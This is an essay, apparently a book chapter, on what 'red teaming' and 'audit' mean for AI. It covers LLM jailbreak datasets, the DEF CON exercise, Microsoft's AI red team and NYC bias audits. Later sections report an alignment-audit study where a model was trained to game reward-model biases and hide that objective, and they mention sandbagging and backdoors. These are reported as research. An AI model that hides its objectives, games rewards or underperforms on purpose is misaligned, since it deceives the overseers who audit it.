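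*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) sorts established red-teaming methods into three families. In alternative analysis, someone makes the strongest possible case for an interpretation other than the dominant one. In a simulation, people act out an attack or another hypothetical event, or assume that a plan has already failed and work out why. In a vulnerability probe, testers collect real evidence of how a system breaks under attack or in extreme conditions. A red team in this older sense doesn't always need an attacker, which matters for the later dispute over chatbots.

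Red teaming needs some freedom from routine, because a team that works through a standard checklist is likely to miss whatever the checklist's author missed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a related warning from earlier writers that red teaming "is not an audit". People who think they are being audited may share less about their weak points.

### Breaking into a live organisation

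In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified computer systems as an enemy might. In the 1990s, groups doing similar work were often called "tiger teams". A US government catalogue of security controls, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describes exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems".

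A network red team tests an organisation's staff as well as its software. It chooses an attacker to imitate, perhaps a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and copies that attacker's methods while the organisation goes about its normal business. The team might send employees fake emails, talk its way past a reception desk or exploit a server that nobody has updated, and then move from one machine to another towards an agreed objective. It also checks whether the defenders notice. Its findings describe how the team got in, what it reached and who failed to stop it. In response, the organisation may need to repair software or retrain reception staff.

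A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. Hired testers systematically examine an agreed set of systems, find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit and estimate the risk from each. Singh and colleagues say that a red team differs by examining technology, people and procedures together. One of their interviewees, a security practitioner they call Will, said, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." He said his job was to tell organisations that they needed a risk assessment. Feffer and colleagues instead describe the red team as modelling an adversary and mapping possible weaknesses from that adversary's viewpoint, while penetration testers actively search for them. So security practitioners had not fully agreed on the meaning of "red team" either when AI developers borrowed the term.

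Until about 2010, most companies were far more likely to threaten a hacker who reported a flaw than to pay one. Google, Facebook and others then made bug bounties, which reward hackers for reporting flaws, standard practice. A bounty hunter doesn't have to imitate any particular enemy and can earn a reward for a single flaw. The company gets many more people searching than it could employ, but it has little control over where they look, and the hunters have no job security.

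### A dataset and a failure rate

Researchers had studied attacks on machine learning systems since at least 2004, but most attacks took technical skill. To make an image classifier mislabel a photograph as an ostrich, for example, an attacker had to calculate changes to the image too small for people to see. Inie, Stray and Derczynski point out in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) that language models removed this barrier. Anyone who could write a sentence could attack the model and judge from its answer whether the attack had worked.

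Two research papers in 2022 gave red teaming the form that machine learning researchers now know best. In February, Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind automated the testing. One language model wrote test questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The method can cover far more questions than people could write, but it finds only what the classifier recognises. Feffer and colleagues note that such classifiers are trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue, which contain only some kinds of offence.

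In August, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported on attacks by several hundred crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The researchers told them to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide what counted as harmful. The workers also rated the answers they provoked. Anthropic published the 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models. But the workers had limited time, and some kept returning to subjects on which harmful answers were easy to get, so subjects that took patience could go almost untested.

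Every part of the older definition had changed. The adversary was now a paid stranger or another model, and did not imitate a particular enemy. The target was a model's side of a conversation, without the staff, buildings and procedures that surround a computer network. Each finding was a prompt paired with a bad answer, and the exercise produced a dataset that researchers could use to calculate a failure rate or train the next model to refuse.

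Red teaming differs from benchmarking, in which a program runs a fixed set of tasks and computes a score, because a person reads each answer and changes the next prompt accordingly. Once somebody saves the prompts and runs them unchanged on a different model, the exercise has become a benchmark run, although people often still call it red teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* compares four widely used "red teaming datasets" that range from 500 adversarial strings to more than 30,000 questions and answers. Their creators also defined harm differently. One dataset's creators defined it as whatever violated a model's safety constraints, another's used a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm, and a third's relied on people's preferences between answers. The same model could therefore do well on one dataset and badly on another.

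A recent example is *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. It reports benchmark results on 1,849 prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download, broke the rules on 44 percent of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 percent, and the best two stayed below 1 percent. The guide also recommends testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code, and having security experts judge whether what it built is dangerous, which is much closer to how red teams test networks. It counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, whereas a network red team would seldom report that a system had blocked a legitimate user.

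| Practice | Who looks for failures | What they test | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military red team | Members of one's own side, thinking as the enemy | A plan and its assumptions | A way the plan could fail |
| Network red team | Specialists who copy a real attacker | A working organisation | A route to something valuable, and whether anyone noticed |
| Penetration test | Hired security testers | An agreed set of systems | Exploitable weaknesses and their risks |
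| Bug bounty | Any outsider who wants the reward | Whatever the owner has opened to them | A flaw the owner can reproduce |
| Language model red team | Experts, crowdworkers, volunteers or other models | A model's answers, sometimes a whole product | Prompts with bad answers, often with a failure rate |
| Benchmark run | A program | A model, on a fixed set of tasks | A score |

### Microsoft's AI red team

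Microsoft's AI red team began within the security tradition and has since taken on most of the other meanings of red teaming. Its founder and leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that he launched it in 2019. Singh and colleagues give the year as 2018, citing a post he wrote for Microsoft in 2023. The field was tiny then, and Siva Kumar recalls a running joke that everybody in it would fit on a 14-foot catamaran.

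In 2019, he says, he would have described his job as emulating "nation-state adversaries" and advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that stay hidden in a network for a long time. His team worried about the three traditional concerns of computer security: whether outsiders could read a system's secrets, tamper with it or put it out of action. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, joined eleven other organisations to publish ATLAS. It catalogued the tactics that attackers use against AI systems and, like his team's work, would have been familiar to a network defender.

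Then OpenAI built GPT-4, and the attacks the team had developed against older machine learning systems stopped working. "We had to retool completely," Siva Kumar says. The team also had to reconsider what red teaming an AI system meant. They added a new kind of adversary, which they call "a teenager with a potty mouth". Curious users with time to spare had discovered many of the most important jailbreaks without a spy agency's resources.

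Siva Kumar's team changed with the job and now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons. In a 2025 article for SC Media, he wrote that its members were fluent in 17 languages, from Flemish to Telugu, and that 95 percent spoke more than one. A model that behaves well in English may not do so in Mongolian, and a security engineer who speaks only English is unlikely to notice. Black Hat MEA's speaker profile *Ram Shankar* describes a talk on the team's tests of more than 100 generative AI applications. The harms it lists range from ordinary security problems and offensive content to persuasion and self-replication.

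In July 2026, Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced Microsoft's alliance with universities, independent researchers and regional experts. Microsoft argued that many of the most serious failures depend on specialist, linguistic or local knowledge that no single company's testers have.

Siva Kumar defends the combination, telling the Microsoft writer Susanna Ray that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin". Microsoft still keeps its conventional red team, which attacks networks, separate from the AI red team. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, says the two increasingly work together because of AI agents, which can look up records, issue refunds or run programs for a user. An agent has all the weaknesses of ordinary software as well as those of a language model.

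### The exercise at DEF CON

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI developers would open their models to public attack at the DEF CON hacker conference. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran the event that August. More than 2,000 people took part, according to Gillespie and colleagues. They included security consultants and doctoral students, but the organisers had removed enough technical barriers that novices and even children could compete.

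Participants tested models from eight companies for 21 kinds of weakness, including factual errors, bias and misdirection. According to CSET, one challenge was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and another was to make it reveal a credit card number that the organisers had invented. The organisers scored the event like a capture-the-flag contest, a standard hacker competition in which players earn points for each problem they solve. They later published the conversations that had produced harmful content, and in 2024 Humane Intelligence built a bounty programme on this dataset.

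The exercise took its venue and scoring from hacking, its published dataset from machine learning, and its use of volunteers from a tradition of public participation in which social media users report offensive posts. But nobody imitated a particular attacker, and almost all of the work was typing prompts. CSET argued that this resembled a software stress test more than a cyber red team. Participants had no occasion to try stealing a model, corrupting its training data or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how it behaves), all of which Google's red team was attempting at the time.

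One of the organisers later agreed that the event was misnamed and admitted to being among the many people who had abused the term. This organiser considers making it harder for a chatbot to say bad things to be brand protection and checking it for bias to be a safety assessment, and thinks neither is red teaming because there is no adversary.

Calling the event "red teaming" probably still helped. The name gave it a place at a hacker conference and gave the White House something to announce. It may also have attracted a larger crowd than an invitation to a public stress test of eight chatbots would have.

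### What red teamers think they are doing

Four groups of researchers have interviewed people who do this work. Inie and colleagues conducted the earliest interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Their 28 participants were prominent in online discussions of jailbreaking, and included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Six called their activity "prompt engineering" and only four called it "red teaming", while others used terms such as "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

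The researchers chose the term "red teaming" themselves, after analysing the interviews. They gave five reasons: the participants were looking for a model's limits, meant no harm, worked by hand, built on one another's discoveries and had an "alchemist mindset", mixing things to see what happened. This definition describes the interviewees better than red teaming in general. It excludes the automated method that DeepMind had published ten months earlier. The researchers themselves say security specialists agree that a red team needs a specific goal, which many of these hobbyists lacked. A conventional red team also reports to the defender, whereas these participants often posted their jailbreaks on Twitter, where attackers could read them.

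By the time of *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, the term was established, but its meaning varied with people's training. The study's 22 participants had created or reused red teaming datasets, and all had backgrounds in computing. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the results reflect academic research more than company red teams. Twenty participants described red teaming as a search. The space of possible prompts is too large to explore fully, so they wanted an efficient way to find prompts that produce harmful answers. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and tried to make the successful prompts varied. The other two had come to the subject from language processing and thought of red teaming as detecting bad content.

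The two views lead to different numbers. Suppose that 1,000 prompts to a chatbot produce 80 hateful answers. The attack success rate is 8 percent, which describes the chatbot. Now suppose that a detector flags 50 of the answers, 40 of them correctly. Its precision *P*, the share of its flags that are right, is 80 percent. Its recall *R*, the share of hateful answers it catches, is 50 percent. Researchers often combine these in the F1 score:

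F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The result here, about 62 percent, describes the detector. Both researchers could report the figure as the outcome of red teaming the same chatbot.

Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, each with one answer. That makes attacks easier to count but leaves out users who lead a model astray over a long conversation.

*Organization Matters* looks at the workplace instead. Its 17 participants, all in China, included company employees, outsourced testers, product managers and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. The study found that organisations marginalised some of their red teamers, seldom started from the needs of actual users and often discovered harms to vulnerable people only after release. It attributes these problems to organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy". A small, young sample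 from one country cannot show how common they are elsewhere. The researchers excluded two people who red-teamed AI systems in textile factories because substandard cloth was not the kind of harm to users they were studying, though a safety engineer would probably have included them.

Singh and colleagues asked about the word most directly, interviewing 26 practitioners and participants and observing three public events. Some of them work at Data & Society and the rest at the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that helped host the DEF CON exercise. Many people with a security background objected to the new usage. Gavin, a pseudonymous security practitioner, said his colleagues get "really salty" when others include fairness and ethics: "They say, that's not really red-teaming." Will thought much of the work was ordinary quality control that companies should have finished before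 release, and that a red team is for "the stuff you haven't considered".

Jasmine, who worked on AI safety in industry, said that red teaming makes up for the lack of good evaluations of generative models, so "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent". Paras, another practitioner, said that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

### Security theater, and other verdicts

The best-known criticism is that AI red teaming verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University based the charge on a survey of research and six exercises: the one at DEF CON and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The exercises differed in almost every respect. Some ran for a single round, while others used early results to decide what to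 test next. Testers sometimes looked for specific threats to national security, but more often for "harmful" behaviour in general. The public could see examples of what had gone wrong in only half of the cases, and a full dataset of attacks in only one.

Feffer and colleagues accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea" and allow that companies may use it effectively in private. But they object to offering it as an answer to every regulatory concern when nobody has said which risks a team looked for or what would happen if it found one. They propose a list of questions for organisers, such as how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's, and who has to fix the problems they find.

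Given the public record of early 2024, "theatre" is a fair criticism of how companies and officials used the term "red teaming". It is a weaker criticism of the tests themselves, because the evidence is limited to what companies chose to publish. The label also seems wrong when a finding leads to a fix, as when Anthropic trained a new classifier against the jailbreak Amazon had found in Fable 5.

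*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a different complaint, that AI companies have kept the attacks and dropped the critical thinking. A company that tests a finished model has already decided what to build, for whom and with what data. The paper proposes red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. This is faithful to the Fort Leavenworth tradition, and close to Will's view of the job. (The agreement is not quite independent, since two of the paper's three authors belong to the same alliance that helped write the Data & Society study.)

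The proposal's drawback is its breadth. It includes legal staff, managers and ethicists in red teaming, and the paper compares the activity to acceptance testing and even to drafting a research paper. Under so broad a definition, a company could satisfy the requirement through discussion alone. Executives can dismiss a sceptical memo more easily than a demonstration that somebody got into the payroll system.

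Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, ask who does red teaming and whose values guide it. They compare it with content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Platforms at first relied on their own employees and a rule of thumb, "Feel bad? Take it down", and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Later they sent much of the work to contractors overseas, and the public was slow to learn what years of viewing violent and abusive material did to these workers. AI companies have likewise turned to employees, who may be unable to refuse the task or speak about it publicly, and to crowdworkers and outside vendors. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4. Gillespie and colleagues say that companies in such partnerships often compensate experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model.

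The essay draws on the history of content moderation, not on a study of red teamers, so it identifies a risk without measuring it. But it explains something the other critics pass over. When red teamers attack a network, its owner can usually say what counts as a breach, but when they try to provoke a bad answer from a chatbot, somebody has to decide which answers are bad. In Anthropic's 2022 project, crowdworkers made that decision thousands of times.

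Defenders of the wider meaning reply that AI systems can fail without an attacker. An Air Canada chatbot that no one had hacked invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline had to answer for it in court. Singh and colleagues describe a 2023 contest in which participants looked for innocent requests that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. The prompt "people eating fried chicken and watermelon" produced racist stereotypes of black people. A team that only imitated hostile states would have missed both failures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which shares three authors with the security theater paper, offers a compromise by treating AI red teaming as a specialised development of cyber red teaming.

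The reply shows that somebody should test how AI systems treat ordinary users, but not that this is a red team's job. Will could answer that Air Canada needed better quality control. Security purists insist on an adversary, but the military practice they inherited was broader. It included imagining that a plan had failed for any reason, so the term's history doesn't settle whose definition is right.

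### What the loose word did

The looseness of the term "red teaming" made agreement easy. Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts, including people at leading AI companies, and 98 percent agreed that companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Yet Feffer and colleagues, who cite the survey, found no consensus on what such a team should do. Eisenberg's argument for strategic ambiguity predicts this kind of result. A question that specified the adversary, the target and the threshold for failure would surely have divided the respondents.

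By keeping the name "red team", institutions could also change an existing team's work instead of starting a new team. Siva Kumar could hire a linguist and a psychologist into a team built to imitate foreign spies and still call it the AI red team. President Biden's 2023 executive order defined the term to cover harmful outputs as well as security flaws, following a change that companies had already made.

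The ambiguity has done limited damage among testers because they know about it. They argue over the boundaries in interviews and at conferences, and they can inspect one another's results. Microsoft's two red teams are a reasonable example of a trading zone, since they don't have to agree on a definition before they attack the same agent. One can look for a stolen password and the other for a persuasive lie, and each can see whether the other's attack worked.

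Customers and officials have a harder time knowing what red teaming involved. OpenAI's document on GPT-4 used "red teamers", "for simplicity", for everybody who had done stress testing, boundary testing or red teaming. It called for clearer terminology in a footnote, but a reader who skipped the footnotes would not know that the term covered several activities. Someone who reads today that experts have red-teamed a product still cannot tell whether those experts tried to steal the model, spent a month looking for ways it might hurt a lonely teenager, or ran 1,849 prompts overnight.

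## Audit: four meanings of an independent check

An audit is an examination against stated criteria, reported to someone who relies on it. That person needs to know who the auditor was and how much access the auditor had. Accountants, social scientists, lawmakers and machine learning researchers have all applied the word to AI, with different expectations on both points.

| Kind of audit | Auditor | Criteria | Access | Who relies on the result |
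|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | A licensed accounting firm, paid by the company | Published accounting rules | The company's books, records and staff | Shareholders and lenders |
| Audit study | Researchers or campaigners, usually uninvited | Equal treatment of people who differ in one respect | Whatever an ordinary applicant or customer can see | Courts, lawmakers and the public |
| Compliance audit | Anyone who meets the law's definition of independence | The calculations or checks that the law prescribes | Often just data from the employer or the tool's maker | Regulators, and people subject to the system |
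| Alignment audit | Researchers who don't know what is wrong with a model | Whether they find its hidden objective | Anything from conversation to the model's internal workings and training data | Developers, and researchers who want to know if their methods work |

### The accountant's audit

Financial auditors test a company's accounts by examining ledgers, bank records and contracts and by questioning staff. Published standards govern how they do this. Their opinion covers whether the accounts are free of serious misstatement, not whether the company is well run. Investors who lose money because an auditor was careless can sometimes sue, and regulators can fine the auditor.

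The obvious weakness of a financial audit is that the company pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline audit firms.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can reassure people more than they inform them. As auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for checking its own work. Organisations learned to keep the records that auditors wanted to see. A clean report might then show only that the paperwork was in order, while the public took it to mean that patients or pupils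 were well served. Power described this tendency but did not measure how common it was. AI companies seem especially prone to it, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a testing policy far more easily than that its model is safe.

### Applicants who did not exist

To a social scientist, an audit is a kind of experiment. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion and needed evidence. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers looked for homes to see whether landlords and agents treated black and white people differently.

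Later researchers often sent written applications instead of testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four résumés under names that suggested a black or a white applicant. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more callbacks. Because the researchers had varied the names independently of the qualifications, better qualifications could not explain the gap.

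Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing internet platforms in the same way. They begin with SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM. Travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they noticed that this was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to favour its own flights. Few companies admit this openly, so Sandvig and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to detect such favouritism from outside. Researchers have since done so with "sock puppets", programs that pose as users who differ in one respect.

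Sandvig and colleagues distinguish this sort of audit from financial audits, and in some ways the two are opposites. An audit study has no client, and its subjects do not consent to it. They must not know about it, since an employer who knew would probably behave better. The method is deliberately simple, often a coin toss and a comparison of percentages, because the results may have to persuade a judge.

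An audit study covers only the step it tests. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Most of the studies stopped at the callback, but substantial further discrimination occurred after it.

### New York's bias audit

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants, or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

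The law calls a bias audit "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the tool's maker, or have a financial interest in either. But auditors need no licence, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that a tool's maker may also commission the audit.

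The central calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 30 percent and 40 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule."

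The employer in this example can keep using the tool. The law requires the employer to publish the 0.75 but sets no passing score, and the city's guidance confirms that employers do not have to take "any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and an applicant could cite the published figure in a lawsuit.

Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which no group falls below 0.8 by sex alone or by race alone. Among the combinations, only Native American and Alaska Native women fall below 0.8. Their ratio is 0.789 because the tool selected seven of the 17 who applied, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, on the reasonable ground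 that such small numbers are unreliable. An auditor could therefore lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a large disparity. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. But an employer might interview only the top 20 applicants, and if 18 of them are men, the selection rate is 2 percent for women and 18 percent for men, a ratio of 0.11.

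The required calculations are simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply. They found problems with the law's metrics and data requirements, and wrote a set of lessons for other cities.

### What employers published

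For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job seeker would. In late 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some were not advertising jobs in New York at the time, and others may not have used such software. Even those that did use it may have been exempt, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find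 no audit and cannot tell whether there should have been one. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers decide what to post, and the law gives them a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case can cost far more. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many hiring tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

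For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger set, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because the reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each on average, and a single low ratio puts an audit among the 53 percent.

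Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

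Suppose that a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or about 27 percent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60 percent. The audit would report equal rates of 40 percent, but the women's true rate could be anywhere from two-thirds of the men's to one and a half times as high.

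By this method, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28 percent.

About one in six reports used test data instead of real applicants' results. Some auditors generated the scores with a random-number function, so their audits measured little besides random numbers.

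### Auditing the enforcers

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received many. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she called the bias audit "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept" and said that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination.

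The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work that December. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

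Those 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comparison therefore leaves out employers that had posted nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells audits under the law.)

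The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and is paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

Two newer state laws address the same problem without requiring an audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell employees when they use it. New York's audit law only requires employers to measure and publish such effects. Like the Illinois law, Connecticut's relies on notices. It takes effect in October 2027, and courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

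The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its audit requirement only to the largest online platforms and search engines. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that they must undergo an independent audit every year.

### Searching for a planted objective

Machine learning researchers call a model aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. In an alignment audit, they look for unintended goals in a model that may behave well whenever somebody tests it. This use of "audit" has little to do with compliance.

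In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an experiment testing whether such a search can succeed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the design. A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. For example, if a reward model wrongly gave long answers higher scores, a language model with this objective would pad its answers. The red team also trained the model not to reveal the objective. Other teams, which had not been told the objective, then tried to discover it by questioning the model, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

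Three of the four teams succeeded. They depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

Marks and colleagues could grade the auditors' answers because they had planted the objective themselves. Nobody has a known answer to check against when auditing a company's accounts or a model that has gone wrong by accident. The design also makes an auditor's employer less important. A financial auditor has to be independent because a favourable opinion might be worth money. In this experiment, a team could work for the developer and still provide a fair test, as long as nobody had told the team what the objective was.

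It is unclear how well success in the game predicts success with real models. Training a model to have a hidden objective may leave traces that an accidental one would not, and auditors who suspect a hidden objective are likely to keep looking. The later *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates alignment auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, and it cites a similar game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

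### What an auditor needs to see

The failure of the team without training data bears on an older dispute over access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send requests to a system and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about what happens inside the system.
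- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can also train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the system's background, such as its training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results.

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had received black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests and may miss a rare failure, such as a backdoor triggered by one secret phrase. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate effective attacks directly and can retrain the model slightly to see whether its safeguards conceal a dangerous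 ability.

Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors direct access, including trade secrets and the risk that somebody will steal the model. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They suggest ways to limit the risk, such as a secure room, or an interface through which auditors can run their own analyses on a model but cannot copy it.

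Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, view black-box access more favourably. They consider it the minimum any auditor should have, and argue that it balances the need for scrutiny against trade secrets, privacy and cost. They would decide case by case how much more access to grant.

A dispute over Amazon's face recognition product shows what outsiders can do with black-box access. The ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through the product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80 percent confidence, when the company recommended 99 percent for public safety uses. The ACLU answered that 80 percent was the default setting. The ACLU's testers needed no special access to find the errors, but they could not show from outside which setting the police used.

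Both sides of the access dispute are right about different audits. Black-box access is often enough for an audit study of discrimination, because one bad answer can prove that a problem exists. An auditor who has to vouch for a model needs to look inside it and at its history, since even a thousand good answers are much weaker evidence that no problem exists. The experiment by Marks and colleagues supports this, though one team's failure is weak evidence.

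A New York bias audit may require less access than any of these. The auditor can calculate impact ratios from a table of past applicants without using the tool. Wright and colleagues note that employers and the auditors they hire typically cannot see the inner workings or training data of software that someone else built.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is a company's use of a weak audit to make its product look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. Gerchick and colleagues note that earlier critics had raised this risk, and the audits they collected include some likely examples. One audit relied only on test data and presented its results on a green, yellow and red dashboard, where every result was green. A software maker wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently left out the number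 of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

These tools may be fair, but the audits could not show that they are. Power's criticism applies here almost unchanged, because the employer can point to a completed audit while the applicant still knows little about the tool.

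Audit-washing describes only part of the New York programme, however. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found included a ratio below 0.8, which an employer trying only to look good would be unlikely to publish. The law also gave researchers data they could not have collected as outsiders, and they used some of it to criticise the law. The more serious fault is that employers with bad results could publish nothing at little risk.

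### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led a proposal for audits of the largest AI developers that would more closely resemble financial audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, including how it protects its models from theft and how its managers make safety decisions.

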